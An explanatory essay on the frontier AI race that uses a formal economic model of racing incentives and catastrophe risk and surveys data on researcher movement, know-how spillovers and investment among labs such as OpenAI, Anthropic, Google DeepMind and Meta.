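# How researcher mobility, the spread of know-how and investment affect the AI race and its safety incentives

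## What is the AI race, and how can people, know-how and money change it?

The AI race is the competition among a few companies to build more capable artificial intelligence before their rivals do. A lab is one of these companies, or the unit inside a larger firm that does this work, and frontier models are the most capable models at a given time. The race matters for safety because a lab that holds a model back for testing, or stops to find out why it misbehaves, gives its rivals time to get ahead.

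Competing labs are connected, though. Researchers change employers, technical knowledge spreads, and a few cloud companies supply several rivals at once. Each of these changes what a lab stands to gain by hurrying, which can lead it to take more care or less.

### The labs and what they compete for

Five American labs had the most computing power in 2025 and 2026, according to *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. They are OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) measures computing power in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip. At the end of 2025, OpenAI could use the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.6 million,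 Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's lab 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. Some of these figures are rough, and DeepMind's could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million.

Computing power is only a rough guide to who leads. Anthropic came third on that list, yet a portfolio manager in Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) named it beside OpenAI as a company that Meta and SpaceX had not caught up with. The leading Chinese labs have fewer chips and still compete on the quality of their models. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, lists Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu among the makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. How far behind are they? Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days that open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already reached. On 3 December 2026 the best of them, Moonshot's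 Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed by 93 days. (The leading American labs also keep stronger models back from the public, so the distance between the labs themselves is probably longer.)

The most immediate stake in the AI race is business. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026), a critic of the industry, describes a race for market share and investors' cash, which he thought Anthropic was winning as it prepared to sell shares to the public. The bigger stake is a technical lead over other labs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI. If that process feeds on itself, the lab that gets there first may pull away from the others.

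The prize in an AI race is the extra value that goes to whichever lab leads, and a head start is how far ahead one lab is of another, measured in time. Decisiveness is how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning the prize. A three-month head start could be worth nearly the whole prize in a very decisive race, while in an indecisive one it is worth three months of better sales.

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, which is mainly about the United States and China, Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that the contest has no finish line, and that a lead does not stay valuable for long because rivals copy discoveries quickly and customers switch between models. They doubt that self-improving AI would change this, since shortages of hardware and electricity would slow the leader down and let the others catch up. But a race in the sense used here needs no finish line, only that a lab gains something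 by reaching a level of capability before its rivals. Their objections are therefore about how large the prize is and how decisive the contest is. The faster progress that Amodei reports does not settle either point, because a field can speed up without its leader getting further ahead.

### Why speed and safety draw on the same resources

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) divides a lab's computing power among three uses: serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and research that makes them less likely to cause harm. All three run on the same chips, so a lab that puts another tenth of its chips into capability research has to take them from serving customers or from safety research. If the lab buys more chips, it still has to decide how to divide them.

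Companies face the same choice with staff time. An engineer who can work out why a training run failed can often work out why a model cheats on its tests, but can't do both at once. More spending can speed up safety work only so far, because somebody has to test a finished model, fix the problems found and test it again. Meanwhile, a rival may be releasing its own model. This is the reasoning behind pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability research so that safety work can catch up. The heads of both Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for pacing by the autumn of 2026.

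The conflict is only partial. A model that reliably does what its users ask is safer in some respects and also a better product, and a lab whose model causes a public disaster will lose customers. So every lab has some safety incentive, meaning what the lab itself gains or loses by spending more on safety or moving more slowly. But this incentive leaves out most of the harm, because the lab doesn't bear it.

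Economists call a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the person who causes it an externality. A factory that dirties a river is the usual example. Gan applies the idea to AI: when a lab speeds up, it adds to a risk of catastrophe that all the labs share, and it counts only its own part of the loss. With three labs of equal size, each counts a third. The remainder is the hazard externality, the part of the added risk that falls on others. (Gan's sums cover only what the labs themselves would lose. Adding everyone else's losses would make the externality far larger.)

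### An example with two labs

Suppose two labs each choose once between being careful and going fast. The payoffs below are invented. They stand for whatever each lab cares about, and a higher number is better for that lab.

| A lab's own choice | Its rival's choice | Payoff if know-how stays put | Payoff if know-how leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 6 | 6 |
| Fast | Careful | 8 | 5 |
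| Careful | Fast | 1 | 4 |
| Fast | Fast | 3 | 3 |

When know-how does not spread between labs, a lab with a careful rival gets 6 by being careful too and 8 by going fast. If the rival goes fast, the lab gets 1 by being careful and 3 by going fast. Going fast is better for each lab whatever its rival does, so both go fast and get 3 each, though each would get 6 if both were careful.

That outcome is an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no lab gains by changing its own choice alone. An equilibrium need not be good for anybody. Game theorists call this game the prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the name to the real labs, because AI may be safer if they all slow down together, but a lab that slows down alone risks losing.

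The payoffs need not reflect greed. A lab may sincerely want AI to go well and believe that it is the one most likely to take precautions, so it sees falling behind as a loss for safety as well as for profit. In the example, these good intentions can make the payoff of 1 feel even worse. Shaya Zarkesh, a former Anthropic researcher, argues that Anthropic's belief that it must lead, because only it will be careful enough, has sped up the race. Faisal (2026) covers Zarkesh's open letter in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance*.

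If know-how leaks, the careful lab soon picks up the fast lab's discovery without paying for it, and the payoffs become 5 for the fast lab and 4 for the careful one. A lab then gets 6 by being careful and 5 by going fast if its rival is careful, or 4 and 3 if its rival is fast. Being careful is now each lab's best choice whatever the other does, and both get 6 without an agreement. Other changes to the payoffs would encourage labs to go fast.

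The leak worked because it removed both of a lab's reasons to go fast: the temptation to beat a careful rival (8 points against 6) and the fear of losing to a fast one (1 against 3). It moved 3 points from the fast lab to the careful one, and any leak of more than 2 points would have had the same effect. A leak of 1 point would have left the fast lab with 7 and the careful one with 2, so both labs would have kept racing.

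Suppose know-how leaks as before, but investors now favor whichever lab is ahead. Their money adds 2 points to the payoff of a lab that is fast while its rival is careful, and takes 2 points from the rival's payoff. The payoffs return to 7 and 2, and both labs race again.

The example assumes that a leak changes nothing when both labs are fast, but two fast labs would presumably learn from each other too. If that made racing together worth 5 to each of them instead of 3, a lab facing a fast rival would do better to go fast (5) than to be careful (4), while a lab facing a careful rival would still do better to be careful (6) than to go fast (5). There would then be two equilibria, one with both labs careful and one with both fast, and each lab's choice would depend on what it expected the other to do. A formal model of the race needs a basis for such numbers. The example shows only that leaks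 can change a lab's best choice, and that the direction of the change depends on which payoffs the leaks affect.

### What moves between labs

The leak in the example is a spillover, a benefit that one lab gets from another's research without paying for it. Arbel and Tokson cite the case of Google, which developed the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and published it in 2017. OpenAI then used it to overtake Google.

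The effect of spreading know-how depends on what kind it is. Capability know-how is knowledge of how to make models more able, and its spread helps the labs that are behind catch up. When labs share or leak knowledge of how to make models safer or test whether they are safe, which we can call safety know-how, being careful gets easier for everyone. Some knowledge is of both kinds, such as a technique that makes a model follow instructions. The distinction is still useful because a lab has a commercial reason to guard its capability know-how and much less reason to guard its safety know-how.

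Some knowledge hardly spreads, partly because it is tacit, meaning that it is skill nobody has written down and it moves mainly with the people who have it. Arbel and Tokson give the examples of stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, where leads have lasted for decades partly because of tacit manufacturing knowledge. They think AI know-how spreads more easily, but they include the poaching of researchers among the ways it spreads. This suggests that published papers don't contain everything a lab needs.

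People are the first of the three flows. Researchers move when a rival hires them or when they leave to found their own lab, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI. They take with them their tacit knowledge and their opinions about how a lab should behave. This can make labs more careful. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down, which then become much more interested in the practice. Amodei heads Anthropic and is describing its good influence, so his account should be discounted somewhat. Movement can also make labs less careful. If the most worried researchers all leave for the same employer, the labs they left have fewer people who will object to a hasty release.

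Know-how also spreads without anyone changing jobs. Labs publish papers and release open weights, and spies may steal what the labs keep secret. Through distillation, a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. Rivals can also learn that an approach works from seeing the product, even if its maker explains nothing. Leaks may make labs more careful by shrinking the reward for getting there first, as in the two-lab example, and any lab can adopt published safety methods. But a leader that sees its head start shrinking may speed up to keep it. Amodei concedes a related point about his own company, that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

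Labs get money from investors and customers, and they spend much of it on computing power. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of the chips they use, sometimes from competitors. Google is one of their suppliers, and SpaceX rents capacity to both Anthropic and Google. More money may make a lab more careful, because a lab that is not about to run out of cash can afford to delay a release and to pay people who bring in no revenue. It may make a lab less careful if investors expect fast growth, because a lab that needs another round of funding next year has to look like a leader when it seeks that funding.

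## How does a standard model of the race work, and what does it hold fixed?

The payoffs in the two-lab example were invented. A formal model derives them from assumptions about what labs earn and how much danger they create. Economists were building models of research races decades before modern AI. In Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), identical firms each pay for a chance of finishing an invention early, and the first to finish takes the whole prize. Dasgupta and Stiglitz's *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D* (1980) found that competition in research speeds up innovation, possibly beyond the point that is best for society. In Harris and Vickers's *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), rivals adjust their effort along the way. In its main model, the leader tries harder than the follower, and efforts rise as the gap narrows.

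Gan's November 2026 model adds the possibility of a disaster that ruins all the competitors, which can't happen in a patent race. Gan publishes the derivation along with the numbers, so we can follow the whole argument and see where it is weak.

### What each lab chooses

The race covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides only what share of its computing power goes to capability research, and it keeps that share throughout. Safety research gets 5%, and customers get the rest. Computing power doubles every six months whatever the labs do.

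In the model, a lab that uses half its computing power for capability research gets through takeoff in 18 months. Halving that share lengthens takeoff to only about 22 months, rather than doubling it, because research has diminishing returns (four times the computing power gives twice the speed) and a slower lab has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages.

### What a lab stands to gain or lose

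A lab's payoff is the product of three things:

payoff = chance of survival × discount for waiting × (expected prize + stake)

In symbols this is e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (Πp + B). The letters are easier to follow one at a time.

H is the cumulative hazard, the danger of catastrophe added up over the whole takeoff period and averaged over the labs. The catastrophe in Gan's model is a loss of human control over AI, and if it happens at any lab, every lab loses everything. An H of 1.39 means a 75% probability of catastrophe.

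T is the month the lab reaches the end of takeoff, and r is the discount rate, which accounts for money being worth more the sooner it comes. Gan sets r at 3% a year, or 0.25% a month, so discounting gives the lab only a weak reason to hurry.

One lab wins the prize, Π, and p is a lab's chance of winning it. This chance depends on the gaps between the labs' arrival dates. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ measures how decisive the race is. If κ is zero, arriving early doesn't help, and if κ is very large, the first lab to arrive almost certainly wins. Gan uses 0.075, so a head start of one year multiplies the odds by about 2.5. A lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals then wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three were level.

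B is a stake that every surviving lab keeps, whether or not it wins the race. In the baseline the prize is 3B, so the winner ends up with 4B and each of the others with B. With three labs, the prize is half of the industry's final value, and Gan writes this fraction as π = 0.5.

Suppose all three labs arrive together and survive. Each expects a third of the prize plus its own stake, which comes to 2B. If one lab arrives a year before the others, its expected payoff rises to about 2.65B (before discounting) and theirs fall to about 1.67B each. The combined payoff is 6B in both cases, so each lab wants a head start even though it only shifts value from the other two.

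### What a month of delay is worth

Going slower lowers the cumulative hazard by giving safety researchers more time to learn. In the baseline, each month of their work cuts all later hazard by about 8%. But going slower also adds to the cumulative hazard, because people live with dangerous models for longer before anyone knows how to control them.

The value of a month, V, is the net effect: how much one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard. When labs put half their computing power into capability research, the extra knowledge lowers H by about 0.108, and the extra exposure raises it by about 0.026. The difference, before rounding, is 0.083, which Gan writes as 8.3% a month. (This isn't 8.3 percentage points of risk. Lowering H from 1.39 by 0.083 takes the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%.)

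At least in the baseline, V falls as the labs slow down, because each further month of delay has less hazard left to remove. V would be negative if safety researchers learned nothing, because delay would only prolong the danger. In Gan's calibration, neither a racing lab nor an industry acting together would then want any delay.

### The racing hurdle

Suppose one of N evenly matched labs is considering speeding up by enough to save a month. We want to know how large V must be before the lab accepts another month of delay.

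The downside of speeding up is the added danger. Only one of the N labs has sped up, so the average hazard rises by V/N. All the labs are exposed to this rise, but the lab that caused it counts only its own loss.

Arriving a month sooner is worth r in discounting. It also raises the lab's chance of winning the prize by κ × (1/N) × (N−1)/N, which is about 1.7 percentage points with three labs. For a prize of 3B, that increase is worth 0.05B, or 2.5% of the 2B that the lab already expected. The general formula for this percentage is κ(N−1)π/N.

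A lab has no reason to change its speed when the cost equals the gain, so V/N = r + κ(N−1)π/N. Multiplying both sides by N gives

V = Nr + κ(N−1)π

The right-hand side is the racing hurdle, the cut in risk that one more month of delay must bring before a lab accepts it. With N = 3, r = 0.25% and the values of κ and π above, it has three components:

- 0.25% a month for discounting, which would be there even if the labs acted as one.
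- 0.50% for the hazard externality, because each lab counts only a third of the loss it causes.
- 7.5% for the contest over the prize.

The sum is about 8.3% a month.

Now suppose a common rule sets the same research share for every lab, chosen to maximize their joint payoff. The labs all arrive together, so no lab's odds change, and the joint payoff includes all of V. The hurdle under this rule is just r, or 0.25% a month. A racing lab therefore rejects any delay that doesn't remove at least 33 times as much hazard as the common rule requires.

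Gan proves that two or more racing labs go faster than they would under the common rule, as long as V rises with the research share and no lab is already at its maximum. The proof doesn't depend on the particular numbers, though the size of the difference does.

### What happens in the baseline

In Gan's model, racing labs get through takeoff in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they take 69 months, and the probability is 6%. Gan also calculates what would happen if only one of the two forces behind the race were present.

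| Situation | Hurdle (% a month) | Share of computing power in capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 8.3 | 50% | 75% |
| Labs compete for the prize, but each counts all the hazard it adds | 2.75 | 3.1% | 33% |
| Each counts a third of the hazard, but arriving early wins nothing | 0.75 | 0.33% | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 6% |

The common rule in this table holds the research share at 0.06%, close to a halt, for almost six years. If the rule may delay the end of takeoff by at most a year, the best share is 7.7% and the probability of catastrophe is 47%. So more than half of the drop in risk depends on the labs accepting a delay of more than a year. The rule also serves only the labs and leaves out what customers lose by waiting.

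### How far to trust the numbers

The 75% comes from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of regulatory proposals from a group that forecasts AI progress. It is part of a worked example with three companies and an 18-month takeoff, and the group gives the figures "for the sake of example". Gan acknowledges this and calls the baseline a scenario.

The same example also relies on a 40% risk figure, which matters about as much. The AI Futures Project supposes that risk would fall to around 40% if independent assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan instead treats 40% as the risk after a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff, and uses it to calculate how fast safety researchers learn. But a pause is a different policy from a cap on risk, and delay helps in this model only because of what researchers learn during it. If the pause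 left the risk above about 49%, no value of κ would make 50% research an equilibrium.

Nobody has measured κ either. Gan assumes that racing labs put half their computing power into capability research, then solves for the κ that would make this their preferred choice. The contest makes up 7.5 of the 8 points between the two hurdles largely because Gan assigns to it whatever discounting and the hazard externality don't account for. Only the product of κ and π matters, so a large prize in an indecisive race fits as well as a small prize in a decisive one. The results are also sensitive to κ. If the race is half as decisive, labs put 8% into research and the risk is 49%. If it is twice as decisive, they put in 95%, the most the model allows, and the risk is 81%.

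The assumed racing share of 50% is roughly realistic, though it may be too low. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, and its figures imply about $2.7 billion for serving customers, which would put research at about 60% of the total. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) collects other estimates. OpenAI put about three quarters of its compute spending into research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025. Anthropic's filing for its share sale implies that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers, but that includes free users, internal use and safety work. The exact share has little effect on the model's result. When Gan assumes a racing share of 25% or 75% instead and refits κ, the risk from racing is 66% or 79%, respectively.

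I think a bigger problem is that even with perfect data on how labs divide their chips, we could not tell why a lab races hard. It may believe that the contest is very decisive, or it may believe that the danger is small.

At a full-speed risk of 10%, the value of a month is 0.63%, less than the combined 0.75% from discounting and the hazard externality. Labs would then put more than half their computing power into research even if there were no prize. If the full-speed risk is below about 11.8%, no κ fits the assumed racing share. The surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have medians below that, at 5% to 10%, though Gan argues that the probability in the model should be higher than in the surveys because the model assumes a fast takeoff.

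The level of risk also affects how much of it can be attributed to the contest. In the table, making early arrival worthless cuts the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. But if each lab first has to count all the hazard it adds, the risk falls to 33%, and then removing the contest closes only 39% of the original gap. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts a third of the hazard acts as if every gain from speed were three times as large, so once it counts the full hazard, the pull of the prize drops from 7.5% to 2.5% a month, even though the prize is unchanged.

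Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap. When Gan assumes a full-speed risk of 25%, this average falls to 44%, and the whole gap shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. Racing labs still go much faster than the common rule prescribes, with a hurdle about seven times as high, but the prize is no longer the main reason.

The equilibrium also depends on the length of takeoff. If takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no value of κ makes 50% research an equilibrium. If κ stays at 0.075 but takeoff shortens to a year, the labs move to the maximum research share of 95%. The median forecasts of takeoff length that Gan cites range from 9 to 18 months.

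### Choosing once and never looking back

A lab in this model picks its research share at the start and can't change it when a rival pulls ahead. Reinganum, an economist who worked on patent races, criticized the models of Loury and of Dasgupta and Stiglitz for the same limitation. She argued that a rival may win at any moment, so a realistic model must let a firm adjust its spending during the race.

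Letting competitors adjust during the race can change its outcome completely. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) showed that a follower should drop out if the leader can guarantee staying ahead, even with a tiny head start, but competes hard if it has a chance of leapfrogging the leader. For AI labs, a leaked method or a few good hires could provide that chance, and a model with constant shares cannot represent either.

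It is less clear how real competitors respond to their position. In *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment*, a laboratory test of Harris and Vickers' theory, leaders did not invest more than followers who were fairly close behind, and the size of the gap mostly didn't have the predicted effect. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who were behind took more risks, which suggests that position matters for safety in particular. That result came from exploratory analysis, though, and the players endangered only themselves, so the hazard externality was missing. Neither experiment shows how a lab with billions of dollars at stake would behave, but they do give a reason to doubt that it would behave the same way whether ahead or behind.

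### What would move if people, know-how and money could

Some of the other fixed assumptions are reasonable for the present. Doubling every six months is fourfold growth per year. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's compute spending is growing at that rate, and OpenAI's is growing threefold per year. After accounting for better hardware, Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold per year in 2024 and 2025.

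The assumption that computing power keeps growing is harder to defend when labs slow down. Under the common rule, computing power keeps doubling for 69 months, growing nearly 3,000-fold, while the labs do almost no capability research. Customers might pay for the chips, since nearly all the computing power goes to serving them, but investors who had paid for a race might well stop funding the labs.

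Safety effort is fixed for a more technical reason. Revenue from customers doesn't enter the payoff, so a lab that could choose its safety share would move its customers' computing power into safety research without lowering its own payoff. We therefore can't use the model to predict how much effort a racing lab would put into safety, only what happens when someone imposes an amount. When Gan imposes a 25% safety share on every lab, the labs raise capability research from 50% to 75%, and the risk falls to 54%. With the same safety share and a common rule on research, the risk would be 4%.

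The table lists the main things Gan holds fixed and the flows that could change them. Some of these have large effects within the model. For example, more labs raise the hurdle, and publishing every capability finding immediately would slow the labs to the common rule's pace.

| Held fixed | Gan's assumption | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of labs | Three identical labs | People and money: researchers leave to found a lab, and investors fund it |
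| Growth of computing power | Doubles every six months, however fast the labs go | Money: investors and customers pay for more chips, or stop paying |
| Privacy of findings | Each lab keeps its capability findings to itself | Know-how and people: papers, leaks, distillation and researchers who change jobs |
| Safety effort | 5% of computing power at every lab | All three: safety researchers move, labs share safety know-how, and funders decide what to pay for |
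| The lab as one actor | One payoff, with no disagreement inside the lab | People and money: staff can object or leave, and investors can press for growth |

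## How often do researchers change labs, and what does that do to the race?

In Gan's model, labs never hire from each other, and each lab's discoveries stay inside it. Real labs often hire from each other. These moves can help the labs that are behind catch up, or they can take away people those labs need and widen the gap, so the direction of the moves matters as much as their number.

### Hiring across the AI industry

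*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tracks which companies hired AI workers from which others between 2010 and 2022, using a database of about 535 million employment records. The study treats a job as AI work if its title or description contains one of 213 terms. It counts a move when someone leaves such a job for another listed company in the same market (the United States, Europe or Southeast Asia).

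AI hiring became more concentrated between 2010 and 2022. The 10% of firms that hired the most AI workers made 55.8% of all AI hires in 2010 and 73.0% in 2022. Other hiring was more concentrated throughout, with the top 10% of firms making about 83% of hires.

The firms at the center kept changing, though. Li and colleagues scored each firm with PageRank, a formula that gives a firm a high score when it hires from other high-scoring firms, and called the top tenth the core. In the United States, 72.6% of the firms in the AI core were still in it a year later, compared with 90.5% in the network for other work. In Southeast Asia, the figures were 32.0% and 79.8%. Some of this turnover may be noise, because far fewer people change AI jobs than other jobs, and in a small network a few job changes can move a firm into or out of the top tenth.

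Firms with better positions in the network tended to have higher valuations. When a firm's score rose by one standard deviation, its value the following year was about 2.3% higher, after controlling for workforce size and assets. Firms that rose sharply in the ranking gained about 10% in value relative to similar firms that didn't. The link to earnings was weaker and may be due to chance. As Li and colleagues point out, a firm with improving prospects may attract both talent and investors, so these results don't show whether the new hires brought anything useful with them.

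The study's data are even less informative about the frontier labs. The study leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic because they were not publicly traded, and its ten most central American firms include JPMorgan Chase, Walmart and General Motors. The data also end in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out.

### Moves between the frontier labs

Newer figures come from companies that count public career profiles. One of them, Zeki Data, tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports the results. In the second quarter of 2023, Google DeepMind hired about 12 such people for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it hired about 2 for each departure. In 2025, Meta hired 3 for each departure, OpenAI 5.7 and Anthropic 22.

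Most people who leave DeepMind go straight to a competitor. Of those who left in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Anthropic was already drawing engineers from its rivals a year earlier. Fortune (2025) reported figures from SignalFire, a venture capital firm, showing that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. For DeepMind the ratio was almost eleven to one. If these ratios compare raw counts, they exaggerate Anthropic's pull, because it had far fewer engineers to lose. SignalFire also found that Anthropic had kept 80% of the employees it hired over the previous two years, DeepMind 78% and OpenAI 67%. But Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) cautions that retention is hard to judge at companies as young as Anthropic and OpenAI.

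Fast growth distorts most of these measures. According to another data company, People in AI, the median researcher at Anthropic had been there for 0.8 years in August 2026. The Chinese commentator 宁 (2026) reports this figure in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* and notes that Anthropic's research staff had grown by about 150% in a year. With that growth, about 60% of the staff would have joined within the year even if nobody had left.

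People in AI also found that Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785, whereas Zeki had found three hires for each departure in 2025. The two counts cover different periods and different jobs, and People in AI relies on what people write about themselves on LinkedIn. The ratios are rough, but both counts show that Anthropic was growing fast and that Meta was having trouble keeping people.

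Meta's trouble came despite high pay. In 2025 it reportedly offered researchers signing bonuses of up to $100 million to join its new superintelligence lab. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, confirmed that Meta was making offers, but a Meta spokesman denied that anyone had received a $100 million bonus. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, a contemporary digest, counts at least 16 scientists and engineers whom Meta hired from rivals that summer, including ten from OpenAI. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reports that OpenAI responded with retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million. By November 2026 Anthropic's staff cost it more than $100,000 per person per month, according to *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026).

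Several of Meta's recruits soon left, some for OpenAI. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) lists other things researchers look for, including computing power, a say in what gets built and freedom to follow their own technical approach. Shares in a company about to go public also attract researchers, and Meta and Google can't offer those.

Some of the best-known people in the field moved in 2026. 钛媒体's *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026) recounts that Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, joined the Anthropic team that handles pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. In June, Google lost two senior researchers within a day of each other. Noam Shazeer, who co-led its Gemini models, went to OpenAI. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein structures, went to Anthropic, and two of his AlphaFold colleagues soon followed.

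Researchers also change labs in China. Nearly 70 technical specialists left ByteDance's main AI research team in a year, and about 30 of them went to Tencent, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026).

### New labs, and deals that hire a team

Some people leave to start their own labs. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab, and Ilya Sutskever, its former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence. David Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. In August 2026, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had been there for 27 years, left with three senior colleagues to found Discovery Loop.

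New labs also have trouble keeping their people. Thinking Machines raised about $2 billion in its first round, yet Meta had hired five of its founding members by April 2026, according to Invezz's *Inside the great AI talent war draining startups, powering Big Tech's ambitions* (2026). That summer another founder, Lilian Weng, reportedly went back to OpenAI to work on AI that improves AI. Safe Superintelligence lost its chief executive to Meta. In Gan's model each extra lab raises the racing hurdle, but that effect may not last if a new lab's founders return to the big companies within two years.

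A big company can also hire most of a startup's staff without buying the startup. It hires the founders and key researchers, then pays the startup for a non-exclusive license to its technology. Much of that payment goes to the startup's investors. 宁 counts at least six such deals, or close variants, worth more than $40 billion in total.

| Buyer | Startup | Reported payment | What the buyer got |
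|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Inflection | $650 million | Nearly the whole team, a license and a promise not to sue |
| Amazon | Adept | About $330 million | Founders, key staff and a license |
| Google | Character.AI | $2.7 billion | Both founders and a license |
| Google | Windsurf | About $2.4 billion | The core team and a license |
| Meta | Scale AI | About $14.9 billion | The founder and 49% of the shares |
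| Nvidia | Groq | $20 billion | A license to its chip technology |

None of these deals went through the full filing that American law requires for large mergers, and 宁 thinks they were designed to avoid it. In January 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices competition in the United States, announced a review of such arrangements. The Justice Department opened a case on the Groq deal. Neither agency had reached a conclusion by early November.

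Shazeer's career includes nearly every kind of move described so far. He left Google in 2021, after it declined to release a chatbot he had helped build, and started Character.AI. Google brought him back with a $2.7 billion deal, and less than two years later he left for OpenAI. In October 2026 what remained of Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, and Disney opened the bidding for some of its remaining licenses at $20 million. The difference between the two sums suggests that Google had paid mainly for people, although Character.AI's models would have lost most of their value with age anyway.

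### What a lab learns by hiring

Economists call it learning by hiring when a firm gains knowledge by recruiting people who already have it. The Chinese outlet 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* describes this knowledge in AI. Part of it is what researchers call a model's recipe, which includes its size, the mix of data, the order of the training stages and a number of tricks. People who have worked on a large model also remember which experiments failed. Hiring them can help a lab avoid repeating those experiments, and a single experiment on a very large model may cost tens of millions of yuan in computing power.

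One recruiter told the outlet that only about 200 people in China could lead large-scale pretraining. Zhou Chang, who had worked on pretraining at Alibaba, joined ByteDance in late 2024. The outlet credits his arrival with laying the basis for Seedance, ByteDance's successful video model. We can't know how ByteDance would have done without him, and people in an industry tend to tell its history as a series of star hires.

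Some know-how spreads without anyone being hired, because candidates sometimes reveal their team's methods in job interviews. 智能涌现 describes interviews as the most frequent source of technical leaks. Apple has sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information from prospective recruits.

A single recruit may bring less than the new employer hopes. Axios notes that research depends on long-standing teams, and a pretraining expert who moves alone arrives without the engineers who made their training methods work. This may be why companies pay so much for whole teams, and why people who leave to found a lab often bring friends.

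### When does a researcher move?

In 1983 the economists Ariel Pakes and Shmuel Nitzan examined when a scientist would take an employer's know-how to a rival, in *Optimum Contracts for Research Personnel, Research Employment, and the Establishment of "Rival" Enterprises*. They concluded that the scientist leaves when the two firms together would earn more after the move than the first firm could earn by keeping the know-how to itself.

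Suppose a researcher's know-how is worth 100 to a lab that has it alone. If the researcher moves to a rival, the old lab keeps the know-how, but the rival now has it too. The outcome depends on how much each lab then earns from it.

| | Each lab earns 60 if both have it | Each lab earns 40 if both have it |
|---|---|---|
| Joint profit if the researcher stays | 100 | 100 |
| Joint profit if the researcher moves | 120 | 80 |
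| Most the rival would pay | 60 | 40 |
| Most the old lab would pay to prevent it | 40 | 60 |
| Result | The researcher moves | The researcher stays |

In the first case, the rival gains 60 from the move and the old lab loses 40, so the rival can outbid the old lab. In the second, the rival gains 40 and the old lab loses 60, so the old lab can outbid the rival.

When three labs race for a single prize, two of them can gain jointly by sharing know-how, because the loss can fall on the lab outside the deal. This example uses Gan's numbers and leaves out discounting and any change in the hazard. A leader that is a year ahead of two level rivals wins the prize 55% of the time, and each rival wins 22% of the time. If one rival hires a researcher from the leader and draws level with it, those two labs each win 42% of the time, and the third lab's chance falls to 17%. If B is the stake that every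 surviving lab keeps, the hiring lab gains about 0.57B and the old leader loses about 0.41B, so their joint profit rises, and that gain comes entirely from the third lab.

Pakes and Nitzan's sum also leaves out harm to people outside the two firms. Suppose that, in the case where both labs earn 60, the move speeds up the rival and adds 30 to the expected losses from an AI disaster (an invented number, like the others in the example). If 4 of the 30 fall on the two labs and 26 on everyone else, the labs' joint total is 116 with the move and 100 without it, so the researcher moves. Once everyone's losses are counted, the move lowers the total from 100 to 90.

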